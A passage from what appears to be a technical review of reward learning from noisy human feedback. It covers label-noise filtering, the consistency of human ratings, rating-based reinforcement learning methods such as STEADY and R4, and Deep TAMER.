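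In the close-prediction pattern, every reversed label belongs to a pair of this kind. The pairs are ranked by the gap between their predicted returns, and every label below a cut-off is reversed. The model therefore receives no correct labels for those pairs and can learn the wrong order. The wrong labels then match its predictions, while correct labels for similar behaviour look like errors, so the filter reinforces the mistake. PEBBLE also continues to train on the correct labels, which may be why it did better on HalfCheetah.

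Two segments can have close predicted returns even if their true returns are far apart. Early in training the reward model is still poor, so some of these pairs may differ greatly in quality, and reversing them does more damage than reversing two nearly equal segments.

A wrong label that evades the filter does not necessarily do harm. One attack used the true labels to find and mislabel the pairs where a wrong label would conflict least with the model's predictions. On Walker, RIME did better under this attack than under uniform errors at every noise level. This may be partly because a label changes the model less when it is close to what the model already predicts.

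If the designer knows which pairs are error-prone, they can be left out of training. For errors on similar segments, Li and colleagues ranked Walker's pairs by similarity and left out the most similar ones, in proportion to the known error rate. This consistently improved on RIME alone. When they treated the error rate as unknown and left out half of all pairs, the method still helped at error rates of 30% and 40%. Similarity is easy to measure without labels, but in practice the designer would first have to find out that similarity causes the mistakes.

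### The same error rate, very different damage

On Button Press with 40% of labels wrong, RIME's average return was 1,238 when the errors were uniform, 2,907 when they fell on segments with different amounts of gripper movement, and 68 when they fell on pairs with close predictions.

Li and colleagues used vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, as teachers, so nobody designed the labeling errors. The models compared pictures from CartPole, a task in which a cart must keep a pole upright. For each model, Li and colleagues also trained an agent on labels with uniform errors at the same rate. Returns closer to zero are better.

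| Teacher | Labels wrong | Return with its labels | Return with uniform errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | 45.8% | −201 | −2,237 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 32 billion | 7.0% | −158 | −22 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion | 0.8% | −46 | −23 |

The smallest model was wrong almost half the time, yet the agent learned to balance the pole fairly well. With the same share of random errors, the agent failed completely. Li and colleagues found that the model made most of its mistakes on similar pictures, such as two poles leaning at nearly the same angle in opposite directions.

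Mistakes matter little when they fall on pairs that are nearly equal. Suppose, as a simplified example, that 900 of 1,000 pairs are nearly equal and the teacher guesses, while the other 100 are clear and the teacher labels them all correctly. The teacher is wrong on about 450 pairs, or 45%. The guesses cancel out, so the reward model learns that the nearly equal segments have similar returns, which is true. It learns from the 100 clear pairs that an upright pole is better than a falling one. If the 450 errors were spread evenly over all 1,000 pairs, about 45 of the clear pairs would also have the wrong label, leaving almost nothing to learn from.

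The two larger models show the opposite pattern, with uniform errors leading to better returns than the models' own errors. These are single training runs, so the difference may be due to chance. In a harder task, where a robot arm moves a football into a goal, the three models were wrong on 30–46% of pairs, and no agent learned the task with either kind of error.

Cheng and colleagues found something similar when they asked five students with no background in robotics to judge a simulated one-legged robot that was learning to do backflips. Nearly 40% of the students' labels disagreed with a reward function written by experts, yet RIME learned to perform several backflips in a row from 100 labels and did much better than PEBBLE. If 40% of those labels had been wrong at random, the 100 labels would have contained about as much information as three reliable answers, which is hardly enough to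 specify a backflip. The students' errors were probably concentrated in pairs where the choice made little difference, and some may have been reasonable disagreements with the experts. The error rate alone therefore does not predict the damage, since a 40% error rate can be harmless when the mistakes are guesses between nearly equal segments, while a 30% rate can ruin training if the errors consistently favour the worse segment.

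## Studies of people: how consistent their scores are

Every simulation needs an assumption about how people make mistakes. Several groups have tested such assumptions by asking people to judge the same thing twice, or many people to judge the same things. On a scale from 0 to 10, a person's second score often differs from the first by a point or two, which is close to the random error used in the simulations. But people's standards also drift, and different people use the scale differently and care about different things. Collecting more scores from the same person does not remove these errors.

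### Scoring the same clip twice

In *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) recruited 90 crowdworkers to judge a robot arm that was learning to press a button. Half clicked "good" or "bad" after each three-second clip of a single movement, and the other half chose a number from 0 to 10. The second 100 of the 200 clips repeated the first 100. Nobody told the workers about the repetition, and three robotics experts who tried the task beforehand did not notice it.

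Workers who used two buttons gave the same answer both times for 76.3% of the clips. Workers who used the scale repeated their exact score for only 25.2%. This rose to 58.2% when scores within one point of each other counted as agreement, and to 77.7% when scores within two points did. The last figure is not significantly different from the result for buttons.

A two-point allowance is generous, though, because a worker who picked at random from 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 would agree with herself 76% of the time. Converting the percentages into an amount of noise is more informative. If the changes between the two scores were normally distributed, the three percentages would imply a random error in each score with a standard deviation of 1.1 to 1.5 points. El Asri and colleagues' main simulation used 1 point on a scale of the same length, which is only slightly less noise than this estimate.

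We can do the same for the buttons. If each click is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, the two answers match with probability (1 − ε)² + ε². A match rate of 76.3% then gives ε ≈ 14%, a little above the 10% that the B-Pref benchmark uses for its Mistake teacher.

Both estimates include only errors that change from one viewing to the next, so a worker who gives the same clip the same wrong score twice appears perfectly reliable.

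### Drifting standards

If a worker's errors were independent, they would mostly cancel over 100 clips, and the worker's average would be almost the same in both halves. A worker who chose numbers from 0 to 10 at random would have only a 26% chance of an average that moved by more than half a point, but the averages of 41 of the 45 workers who used the scale moved by more than that. With buttons, the share of "good" answers moved by more than five percentage points for 33 of 45 workers, compared with about 14 expected from random changes.

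After correcting for the number of tests, Yu and colleagues found a significant change for 27 workers with the scale and 15 with buttons. Their test did not use the fact that both halves contained the same clips, so it probably missed some cases. Upward shifts outnumbered downward ones by 48 to 26, so pooling many workers would not completely remove the drift.

Experts' scores vary as well. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers to rate a research idea in their own field from 0 to 10, and included the same idea in a second survey about three weeks later. The random error in a single rating was about 1.6 points, so one person's two ratings would have to differ by about 4.4 points to be confident that the person's opinion had changed. The average rating rose by 0.44 points, which could be chance.

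The weight the researchers gave to criteria such as originality and clarity hardly changed between surveys, and was more stable than their scores. This is encouraging for score regression, which can easily handle a shift in a rater's overall level by including a separate constant for each session. It can still recover the feature weights as long as the trajectories within a session vary enough.

*Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) found no drift in scores when people rated 20 pairs of chatbot answers on a slider from 1 to 100. However, the study tested for a trend in the average rating, where one person's upward drift can cancel another's downward drift.

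### Different people, different rules

In the robot study, each worker's scores on the scale differed significantly in distribution from those of 84% of the other workers. With buttons, the share was 58%. This gap is partly because a statistical test can detect more kinds of difference in numbers than in yes-or-no answers.

Some of these differences come from leniency, but people also disagree about what deserves credit. In *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies* (Georgiou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 36 people scored a robot from 1 to 10 as it played Set, a card game. The robot had to find the only three cards on the table that satisfied the rules. A wrong choice could still be partly right if it included one or two of the correct cards, or if the three chosen cards satisfied the rules for some of their four features, such as colour and shape.

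A linear formula with these two quantities explained 84% of the variation in a typical person's scores, so people were quite consistent. But seven gave significant weight only to the features, nine only to the correct cards, and 20 to both.

Georgiou and colleagues then used each person's formula to score millions of simulated choices, and trained a neural network on each set of scores. The networks found the right cards on 3.2% to 100% of new boards, compared with 1.8% for guessing. The formulas contained no random error, so noise cannot explain the failures. A likely reason is that the features can be computed from three cards, whereas counting how many of the chosen cards are correct requires solving the whole board. People who knew the game or knew about machine learning did not provide significantly better formulas.

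Despite these differences, numerical scores may be as useful as button feedback. Yu and colleagues calculated how well each worker's feedback correlated with three quantities that learning algorithms try to estimate from it, such as how much better an action is than the policy's usual choice. They found no significant difference between scores and buttons on any of the three (p = 0.97, 0.75 and 0.81). With 45 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest difference.

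### STEADY: sorting scores into two groups

Many algorithms for learning from live feedback expect positive numbers for good actions and negative ones for bad actions. A scale from 0 to 10 does not show where good begins, and the boundary differs between workers. Yu and colleagues' correction, STEADY, estimates it from each worker's own scores:

1. It places each of the first 20 scores in a positive group if it is above average, and otherwise in a negative group.
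2. For each new score, it tries both groups and keeps the choice that leaves them further apart, as measured by the Wasserstein distance. If the groups are equally large and do not overlap, this means choosing the group with the nearer mean.
3. It gives the score a weight, called its confidence. Let A be the share of the score's own group that lies between the two group means, and B the share between the group's own mean and the score. The weight is 1 + A + B if the score lies on the far side of its group's mean, away from the other group, and 1 − A + B if it lies on the near side.
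4. If the score is within three standard deviations of both means, it moves the lowest positive score to the negative group and the highest negative score to the positive group, unless the new score is itself the extreme one.
5. The learning algorithm receives the weight as its reward, with a plus or minus sign according to the group.

Suppose the positive scores are normally distributed with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 1, and the negative scores have a mean of 3. A score of 9 then has a weight of 1.84, and a 7 has 0.84. But a 6 has a weight of 0.98, more than a 7, even though 6 is closer to the negative scores. This looks like a mistake in the published formula, perhaps a misplaced sign.

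Yu and colleagues trained one agent on each worker's feedback with TAMER, an algorithm that treats human feedback as the reward. Each agent then attempted the task ten times on the real robot, where the total reward could range from −50 to 14. On average, agents trained with STEADY earned 4.2 more than agents trained on button clicks, 5.1 more than agents trained on the raw scores minus 5, and 5.0 more than agents trained on scores split into good and bad at 5. All three differences were significant. Agents trained on scores without STEADY earned slightly less than agents trained on button clicks.

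The task suits the method because almost every movement takes the arm either towards the button or away from it. Two groups would describe the movements more crudely if their quality varied gradually. STEADY never discards old scores, so it adapts well to a strict worker but slowly to one who becomes strict halfway through.

### Scoring against comparing

Shah and colleagues (2016) measured how accurately crowdworkers score and compare. They recruited 100 workers for each of seven tasks and randomly assigned each worker to give numerical scores or make comparisons. To make the two groups' results comparable, they converted each scoring worker's consecutive scores into comparisons and counted the mistakes, with a tie as half a mistake. Two of the tasks had no right answers, so for those the table gives the rate of disagreement between workers.

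| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Age from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distance between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Taglines (disagreement) | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
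| Search results (disagreement) | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing was more accurate than scoring in all five tasks with right answers. But by the rough calculation in the theory section, comparing is the better choice only if its noise is at least 20% lower than the noise in the difference between two scores. If all pairs within a task were equally far apart, the error rates would imply that the noise was 39% lower for circles, 34% for notes, 20% for spelling, 15% for ages and 12% for distances. By these estimates, only circles and notes clearly meet the 20% threshold.

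Shah and colleagues also pooled the answers of five workers at a time. For distances, the squared error was then 0.17 with comparisons and 0.33 with scores, a much larger advantage for comparisons than in the error rates. Miscalibration probably explains the difference. The table compares numbers from the same worker, so overestimating every distance does not add errors there, but pooling combines people with different ideas of how long a mile is. For spelling mistakes, which people can count, the pooled errors were almost equal (0.36 and 0.35).

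In Shah and colleagues' study, scoring took 1.4 to 2.3 times as long as comparing, but workers had to enter numbers to score. In the robot study, where every answer was one click, the two groups took almost the same time (29 minutes 56 seconds with the scale and 29 minutes 22 seconds with buttons). *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports no significant time advantage for comparisons, which require people to read twice as many captions. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025), labellers estimated that adding a sum of money to show the strength of each preference took them 6–10% longer. For recorded behaviour, watching probably takes longer than answering, and a comparison requires watching two recordings.

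The tests described so far used different people for scores and comparisons, but *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used the same experts for both. Fifteen experts in Chinese painting, five for each of three types of painting, judged 150 works. They rated every work from 1 to 5 on five qualities and also compared pairs of works. Agreement between experts was 0.80 for comparisons and 0.70 for ratings, on a measure where 1 means identical rankings.

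The experts made 45,900 comparisons but gave only 3,750 ratings. Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons still did better when they used equal numbers of each. Part of the remaining advantage may come from the coarseness of the ratings, since an expert rating 50 paintings on a five-point scale must give many of them the same rating. The ratings were also useful for setting the scale of the scores. Two methods of turning comparisons into scores differed by 0.28 points on average, and by 0.16 when they used paintings whose ratings the experts largely agreed on as reference points.

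### From agreement to a better system

Agreement matters mainly if it leads to better training. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) collected human judgements of translations and used them to train a translation system. Sixteen students rated 800 English translations of German sentences from 1 to 5, and 14 others compared the same translations in pairs. Some items appeared twice. Krippendorff's α measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

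| | Five-point ratings | Pairwise judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters | 0.23 (0.28 normalised) | 0.24 |
| Agreement of raters with themselves | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Reward model's correlation with translation quality | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Quality of the trained system (BLEU) | 28.1 | 27.8 |

The difference in self-agreement was not significant. Normalising the scores, by subtracting each rater's average and dividing by the rater's standard deviation, significantly improved agreement. This was safe because everyone rated the same translations. If the raters had judged different items, normalising could also have removed real differences in quality.

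The translation system started with a score of 27.0 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. Ratings raised the score by 1.1 points and pairwise judgements by 0.8. Human noise does not explain this gap, because the results were almost the same when Kreutzer and colleagues replaced the students' feedback with scores computed from reference translations (28.2 with scores and 27.8 with comparisons). Ratings probably did better because a number carries more information than a comparison, or because of the way the two reward models learned.

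Kreutzer and colleagues also removed the students who most often contradicted themselves. Keeping eight of the 16 raised agreement on ratings from 0.28 to 0.51, and keeping five of the 14 raised agreement on pairs from 0.24 to 0.39. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) cites these filtered figures as evidence that ratings are more reliable than pairs, although agreement was about equal for both before filtering.

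Yet filtering the ratings did not improve the translation system. A standard formula for the reliability of an average over m raters helps to explain why:

$$\text{reliability of the average}=\frac{m\alpha}{1+(m-1)\alpha}.$$

If all 16 students rated every translation, their average rating had a reliability of 0.86 before filtering. With only the best eight, it was slightly higher, at 0.89. For pairs, reliability fell from 0.81 to 0.76, and the reward model became slightly worse. Once a project has paid for many raters, averaging all their ratings can work as well as selecting the best raters.

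The formula agrees with Broukhim and colleagues' measurements of chatbot answers. The reliability of scores for text was only 0.24 for a single rater but 0.74 for the average of about nine raters. However, averaging reduces only the errors that raters do not share.

### Which assumptions hold

The simulations used about the right amount of noise, but real errors have more structure. Errors in one person's scores are clearly not independent, because drift shifts long runs of scores in the same direction. Independence is a more reasonable assumption for scores from different people who work separately.

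Zero-mean error is also a poor assumption for a single rater, because lenient raters are lenient most of the time. Pooling and normalising scores removes much of this bias, but not tendencies that most people share. Broukhim and colleagues found that people gave higher ratings to longer answers and to the second of two answers. Randomising the order turns the order effect into harmless noise. The length effect will train a reward model to favour longer answers, which is an error only if people do not really want them.

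Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that inconsistent raters' scores differ systematically from those of consistent raters. When people rated how harmful various requests were on a 100-point scale, the less consistent half gave scores 13 points lower. Removing inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. The gap in scores may partly be an effect of the scale. Someone who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so high scores and consistency would go together even without any bias.

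Examples from another dataset are harder to dismiss. One person rated the same exchange of greetings with a chatbot 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Among 683 pairs of near-identical items, each pair rated by the same person, 20% had scores at least 15 points apart. A greeting gives people little to judge, so their scores for it may mean very little.

A constant error rate does not fit well either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days. They chose the same answer in 74% of the cases where they had first called it much better, and in 59% of those where they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, so this difference could be chance, but its direction agrees with the Bradley–Terry model, in which mistakes are more common between close options. The students in Kreutzer and colleagues' study also found similar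 translations hardest to compare.

The 74% is a problem for the Bradley–Terry model, though, because under that model people should rarely change their minds about a clear preference. Some of the remaining 26% may have been ties the second time. The rest suggest that people make some errors however far apart the options are, as in the simulations that reverse labels at random, and more errors when the options are close.

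These measurements come from conditions that differ from most uses of reward learning. Pressing a button is an easy task to judge, and raters had to remember only three seconds of it. Yu and colleagues accepted workers with as few as 50 approved jobs, who may have been less careful than people training a robot for their own use. But the scientists' ratings were at least as noisy, so expertise and interest in the subject do not guarantee consistent scores.

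Most of the studies also measure agreement, because they have no true answers to compare the scores with. Shah and colleagues had true answers, but for circles and distances rather than behaviour. None of these studies asked people to score long trajectories with a known return, so we cannot tell from them how closely a person's score follows the discounted sum of rewards that score regression assumes, or how often people judge a long trajectory by its ending.

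## User studies: learning rewards from people's rating categories

People seldom repeat an exact score, so some methods ask only for a rating class, such as bad, neutral or good. The learner must then infer what each class implies about the return. Agents have learned simple tasks from one person's ratings, but the studies are small. Most also measure success by the simulator's built-in reward and don't ask the raters whether the agent did what they wanted.

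### From classes to boundaries

White, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show a person one short segment at a time and ask for one of n classes, numbered from 0. A neural reward model predicts the return $\hat G$ of every rated segment, and the method rescales the predictions to lie between 0 and 1:

$$g=\frac{\hat G-\min\hat G}{\max\hat G-\min\hat G}.$$

It then sets class boundaries $0=B_0\le B_1\le\dots\le B_n=1$ so that each class contains as many segments as the rater put in it. If she called 60 of 100 segments bad, 30 neutral and 10 good, $B_1$ lies halfway between the 60th and 61st lowest predictions, and $B_2$ halfway between the 90th and 91st. Strict and lenient raters therefore get different boundaries without having to explain their standards.

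The model's probability that the rater chooses class i is

$$Q_i=\frac{e^{-k(g-B_i)(g-B_{i+1})}}{\sum_j e^{-k(g-B_j)(g-B_{j+1})}},$$

where k reflects how reliable she is. The product in the exponent is negative only if g lies between the two boundaries, so the class containing g gets the highest probability. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which adds up −ln Q over all segments for the classes the rater actually chose.

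This loss pulls predictions towards the middle of a class, except in the lowest and highest classes. With five equally wide classes and k = 30, a segment rated in the middle class has a loss of 0.48 if g is 0.50 and 0.67 if g is 0.58, even though both predictions fall in the right class. The lowest class is most probable at g = 0 and the highest at g = 1, although White and colleagues describe the pull as a property of every class. With only two classes, the formula reduces to $Q_1=1/(1+e^{-k(g-B_1)})$, an ordinary logistic curve with no pull towards the middle.

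### Good or bad, against better or worse

White and colleagues compared ratings with pairwise preferences in a study of 20 people. Seven trained a simulated two-legged runner (Cheetah), seven a swimming robot (Swimmer), and six taught the one-legged Hopper to do a backflip. Each person spent 30 minutes on each form of feedback, in random order. The study used only two rating classes, "good" and "bad".

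Participants gave about 14 ratings a minute, compared with 8.7 preferences. Each preference covers two clips, so they judged more clips per minute when giving preferences (about 17). The advantage of rating was therefore that it produced more answers in the same time, and each answer of either kind gives at most one bit of information.

On Cheetah and Swimmer, agents trained on ratings did at least as well as agents trained on preferences. One person's ratings on Cheetah produced an agent with a final reward below −10, while most of the other agents ended above 20. White and colleagues also plot results for the three most successful participants in each task, where the agents trained on ratings consistently did better. This comparison adds little evidence because the participants were chosen by their results, and the paper reports no significance tests. Hopper learned the backflip from both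 forms of feedback. The researchers thought the version learned from ratings looked better, but they knew which form of feedback had produced each one.

Participants found comparing more demanding and more discouraging, yet they liked the two methods equally.

Rating categories and comparisons can also be used together. In *ROIAL*, Li, Tucker and colleagues (2020) asked three people walking in a motorised exoskeleton to put each gait in an ordered category and compare it with the previous one. The lowest category identifies uncomfortable gaits that the algorithm should stop trying, which comparisons alone can't do. Comparisons help distinguish gaits within the same category. In simulations, they made the categories noisier than the comparisons because a person has to remember all earlier gaits to categorise consistently, but only the last one to compare.

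### How many classes?

One of the researchers on the rating study also rated Cheetah using every number of classes from two to eight, with three runs for each. Three to seven classes worked better than two or eight. White and colleagues suggest that two classes convey too little information and that a person can't use eight consistently. Their explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from one rater who knew the purpose of the experiment.

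Their results with a scripted teacher suggest another cause. On Walker, more classes led to better performance, but on Quadruped, performance was better with two or three classes than with more. A scripted teacher applies its classes consistently, so inconsistent rating cannot explain the decline on Quadruped.

Rose, White and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning*, attribute such declines to unbalanced classes. Most ratings come early in training, when the agent does almost everything badly, so the upper classes contain few examples. The neural network's settings also matter. With a scripted teacher and two classes, changing the network's activation function raised the return on Cheetah from 130 to almost 300. On Walker, the performance of a tuned version of the method varied less with the number of classes.

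In one set of their experiments, with k = 1, the return on Quadruped was 149 with two classes and 478 with six, the reverse of the earlier finding. The best number of classes evidently depends on both the implementation and the rater, and neither paper establishes a number that others could rely on.

### Adding a regression term

In *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings*, Wu, White and colleagues (2025) keep the class probabilities and add a form of score regression. They argue that cross-entropy treats a rating of 3 as no closer to 4 than to 1, which is true of many classifiers but not of this one. With the five classes above, a segment rated 2 has a loss of 1.7 if its prediction is in the middle of class 3, and 5.1 if it is in the middle of class 4.

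The regression requires a number for each class, so the researchers convert the ratings with a logarithmic formula. For a 50-step segment, ratings of 0, 1, 2 and 3 become target returns of about 0, 3.3, 3.9 and 4.3. The increase from rating 0 to 1 is thus almost five times as large as the increase from 1 to 2, whatever the rater meant by the classes.

The combined loss is

$$L=\frac{L_{\text{class}}}{2\lambda_1^2}+\ln\lambda_1+\frac{L_{\text{reg}}}{2\lambda_2^2}+\ln\lambda_2,$$

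and training adjusts λ₁ and λ₂ along with the reward model. For a given value of either loss, the best λ² equals that loss, so whichever term is currently smaller gets more weight.

In six simulated tasks, with 2,000 ratings each from a scripted teacher, this method consistently beat the original method. With a suitable number of classes, it also beat an agent trained on the true reward, though choosing that number after seeing the results overstates the method's performance. The researchers justify their design by how people give ratings, but no people took part in these tests.

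### R4: ranking one trajectory from each class

Kharyal and colleagues do away with both boundaries and target values. Their method, R4, repeats these steps:

1. Draw one trajectory at random from each class.
2. Predict the returns and rank them, with 0 for the lowest.
3. Take the mean squared difference between the ranks and the class numbers.
4. Adjust the reward model to reduce it.

Suppose a rater has called three trajectories neutral (1), good (2) and bad (0), and the reward model predicts returns of 3, 9 and 5. The ranks are then 0, 2 and 1, and the loss is

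$$\tfrac13\big[(0-1)^2+(2-2)^2+(1-0)^2\big]=\tfrac23 .$$

The good trajectory is ranked correctly, but the neutral and bad ones are in the wrong order. The loss falls to zero once the neutral trajectory's return is above the bad one's and below the good one's. The exact value of that return does not matter, so trajectories in the same class can have quite different returns.

Ordinary ranks jump from one whole number to the next, which gives training no gradient. R4 therefore uses a differentiable sorting algorithm, whose "soft" ranks change gradually when two returns are close. If the returns are far apart, the soft ranks equal the ordinary ones and the gradient disappears, even if the order is wrong. Stronger smoothing keeps the gradient but makes the ranks less accurate. The smoothing strength does not seem to need precise tuning. In a task where a cart balances a double pendulum, 83% of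 runs succeeded across strengths from 0.065 to 1.

### What the theorem guarantees

Kharyal and colleagues prove that a reward function minimises R4's loss if and only if it gives every trajectory in a higher class a higher return than every trajectory in a lower class. This is because each draw contains one trajectory from each class, so its loss is zero only if the returns are in the same order as the classes, and every pair of trajectories from different classes appears together in some draw. The solutions therefore include the rater's true reward function and exclude any reward function that contradicts her ratings.

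The theorem assumes that the ratings contain no errors, that the reward model can represent the true reward, and that the soft ranks are exact. A second version allows small errors in the soft ranks, up to 0.41 when there are four classes.

The loss used by White and colleagues lacks this guarantee, because its pull within classes can rule out the true reward. This comparison is a little unfair, since their formula models raters as making mistakes. If raters err in the way it models and the class boundaries are right, the true reward minimises the expected loss.

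The set of solutions can also be very large. In the earlier speed example, the true reward and the reckless rule "reward equals speed" rank the recorded drives the same way, so both would minimise R4's loss.

For ratings with errors, Kharyal and colleagues split the expected loss for a trajectory into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\text{rank}-\text{rating})^2\big]=(\text{rank}-\text{average rating})^2+\text{variance of the rating}.$$

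The reward model can change only the first part, so it fits the average rating. It ranks trajectories correctly as long as better ones get higher ratings on average. Random slips into a neighbouring class are therefore harmless in the long run, but a rater who consistently overrates flashy failures can make the ranking wrong. This calculation ignores the fact that wrong ratings also change which trajectories R4 draws together.

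### R4 with a scripted teacher

R4 had a higher average return than the earlier rating method in all three tasks tested with fixed sets of rated trajectories. Kharyal and colleagues report a significant advantage in learning speed or final return on every task (p < 0.03), but their table gives p-values of 0.040 and 0.053 for Reacher, in which a robot arm moves to a target.

They also tested R4 on six tasks in which the teacher gave feedback during training. They compared it with the earlier rating method and three preference-based methods, PEBBLE and the later SURF and QPA. The table gives average final returns over five runs.

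| Task | Best preference-based method | Method of White and colleagues | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 627 | 77 | 737 |
| Walker, standing | 293 | 239 | 594 |
| Cheetah, running | 502 | 111 | 748 |
| Quadruped, walking | 142 | 438 | 501 |
| Quadruped, running | 215 | 467 | 451 |
| Humanoid, standing | 30 | 5 | 537 |

R4 performed better on average, but the statistical evidence is weaker than Kharyal and colleagues suggest. They write that R4 learned significantly faster than every rival method in three tasks. At their own threshold of 0.0125, the p-values in their tables support this only for the humanoid task.

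The p-values for final returns look too small. On the walking task for Walker, R4's return was 737 with a standard deviation of 173, and QPA's was 627 with a standard deviation of 199. With five runs per method, the p-value would be about 0.4, but the table has 0.005. A p-value that small would require about 50 independent results per method, so the test probably counted several episodes from each run as separate runs.

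The comparison also gives every method the same number of answers, which favors preference-based methods in one way and rating-based methods in another. Raters would have had to watch twice as many trajectories to give preferences, but a rating can convey more information. For Walker, the scripted teacher sorted the first 40 trajectories into as many as 16 classes and made no mistakes. Such a rating can contain up to four bits of information and a preference only one, but people would be unlikely to use 16 classes so reliably.

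The amount of feedback was probably small as well. PEBBLE reached only 246 on Walker's walking task with perfect labels, but it reached 749 in the tests of RIME with 500 labels, a tenth of which were reversed. R4 may therefore have an advantage only when feedback is scarce.

In a separate test on the double pendulum, Kharyal and colleagues moved a share of the trajectories into a neighbouring class, up or down with equal probability. R4 did about as well with 80% of the ratings moved as the earlier method did with 10%. However, these errors mostly leave the average rating unchanged, which is the case R4's noise analysis covers, so a teacher with a consistent bias would have been a harder test.

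### Eight raters

Eight people then rated recorded clips. Seven of the people rated clips from Reacher, and six rated clips from Hopper, where the task was to hop forward. They chose how many classes to use, could extend the scale if a clip fell outside it, and ended up with between 4 and 12 classes. For each person and task, Kharyal and colleagues took 100 of the ratings, fitted five reward models with each loss and trained an agent on each model.

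| Task | Return with R4 | Return with the earlier method | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −27.7 | −44.6 | 0.005 |
| Hopper | 1,410 | 724 | 0.006 |

R4 also learned significantly faster on both tasks. Both methods used the same people's ratings, so the gap must come from the methods. Part of it may be due to the earlier method's known weakness with unbalanced classes, since several participants put just one clip in a class. The tuned version by Rose and colleagues would have been a stronger baseline. Single-clip classes are also a problem for R4. It draws from every class each time, so a clip that is alone in its class appears in every draw, and a mistake about that clip affects all of training.

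The R4 agents beat the earlier method but still did not perform well on Reacher. Their average return was below −13, the average for the participant-rated clips they had learned from.

R4 did only slightly better with simulated ratings than with human ones, and Kharyal and colleagues conclude that it is robust to the variability of human feedback. The conditions made robustness easier to achieve:

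- The instructions told people what to value. For Hopper, they ranked falling over at once below standing briefly, then a single hop, then several hops in a row. This order closely follows the simulator's reward.
- Participants could skip any clip they were unsure about.
- Seven of the eight were experts in some area of computing, three of them in reinforcement learning.
- Each reward model learned from one person. One rater using 4 classes and another using 12 is variability between people, but no model had to reconcile the two.

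Participants also reported a low workload, averaging 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, though the first three did not receive the questionnaire. Nobody made pairwise comparisons in this study, so the figure does not show that rating is easier than comparing.

### Noise or preference?

Participants often gave different ratings to clips with similar returns under the simulator's reward. Kharyal and colleagues treat this partly as noise and partly as evidence of preferences that the simulator's reward does not include. They measure success by that same reward, so an agent with a high return has learned well if the differences are noise, but has missed some of what its rater wanted if they are preferences.

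Some of the disagreement must be noise, because people often change their scores on a second viewing. Showing some clips twice would have helped estimate how much of it was noise. Participants could also have rated the finished agents.

Other studies use a similar measure of success. *CRED* (2026) gave its participants instructions that defined a true reward, then checked how well the rewards learned from their choices correlated with it. This measures how well people can convey a goal they were given, not whether a robot would learn what they themselves want.

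### Saying how much better

In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) asked participants whether the result suited them. Their raters compare two trajectories with a slider that runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no preference. In their model, the slider position is proportional to the difference in return until it reaches the end of the scale. If a difference of 10 is just enough to move the slider to 1, a difference of 4 moves it to 0.4. Normally distributed noise and rounding then shift the answer.

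If the reward is linear and the rater makes no errors, a slider position short of the end is far more informative than a plain choice, because it confines the weights to a plane rather than to one side of a plane. In a driving simulation with ten features and little noise, the cosine similarity between the learned and true weights after 20 answers was 0.86 with the slider and 0.77 with a three-way choice between "first", "second" and "about equal".

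Pilot trials with three people suggested that slider positions were noisier than that simulation assumed, with a standard deviation of 0.35 rather than 0.1. Wilde and colleagues then ran two experiments, with 18 and 14 participants, in which a robot arm served a drink. People could care about the choice of drink, the arm's speed and height, and its path around a pan. Each method learned from ten answers per person.

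Because the slider gave more information than the choice, rewards learned from it predicted people's answers to new questions significantly better. Participants also watched the trajectory that each learned reward ranked highest and rated how well it fitted their preferences. These ratings averaged around 4 out of 5, with no significant difference between slider and choice. The robot had only 120 trajectories to pick from, so ten simple answers may have been enough to find one that people liked. Participants found the choice slightly easier to use.

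## Experiments on images and text: rewards over high-dimensional inputs

Wilde and colleagues' robot chose from 120 trajectories, each described by a handful of features. A video frame has tens of thousands of pixel values, and a question has a practically unlimited number of possible written answers. In such large input spaces, many reward functions fit the same scores, as in the 63,000-feature LASSO test, and the one that training finds depends on how the model represents its input. Reward models for Atari games and chatbot answers can predict human judgements well even when some of their training labels are wrong, but agents trained on those predictions do not always behave well.

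### Deep TAMER: compressing the picture first

*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) extended TAMER, which treats live human feedback as the reward, to the Atari game Bowling. The input was the two latest screens, each 160 by 160 pixels, or 51,200 numbers in total. The original TAMER uses a linear model, which would need that many weights for each of the game's four actions. A trainer watched the agent play and gave about 1,000 scores in 15 minutes.

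Deep TAMER shrinks the problem before anyone gives a score:

1. An agent plays at random, and a neural network called an autoencoder learns to compress the screens into 100 numbers from which it can rebuild them.
2. The compressing half of the autoencoder then stays fixed. A small network with about 2,000 weights takes the 100 numbers and predicts the trainer's score for each action.
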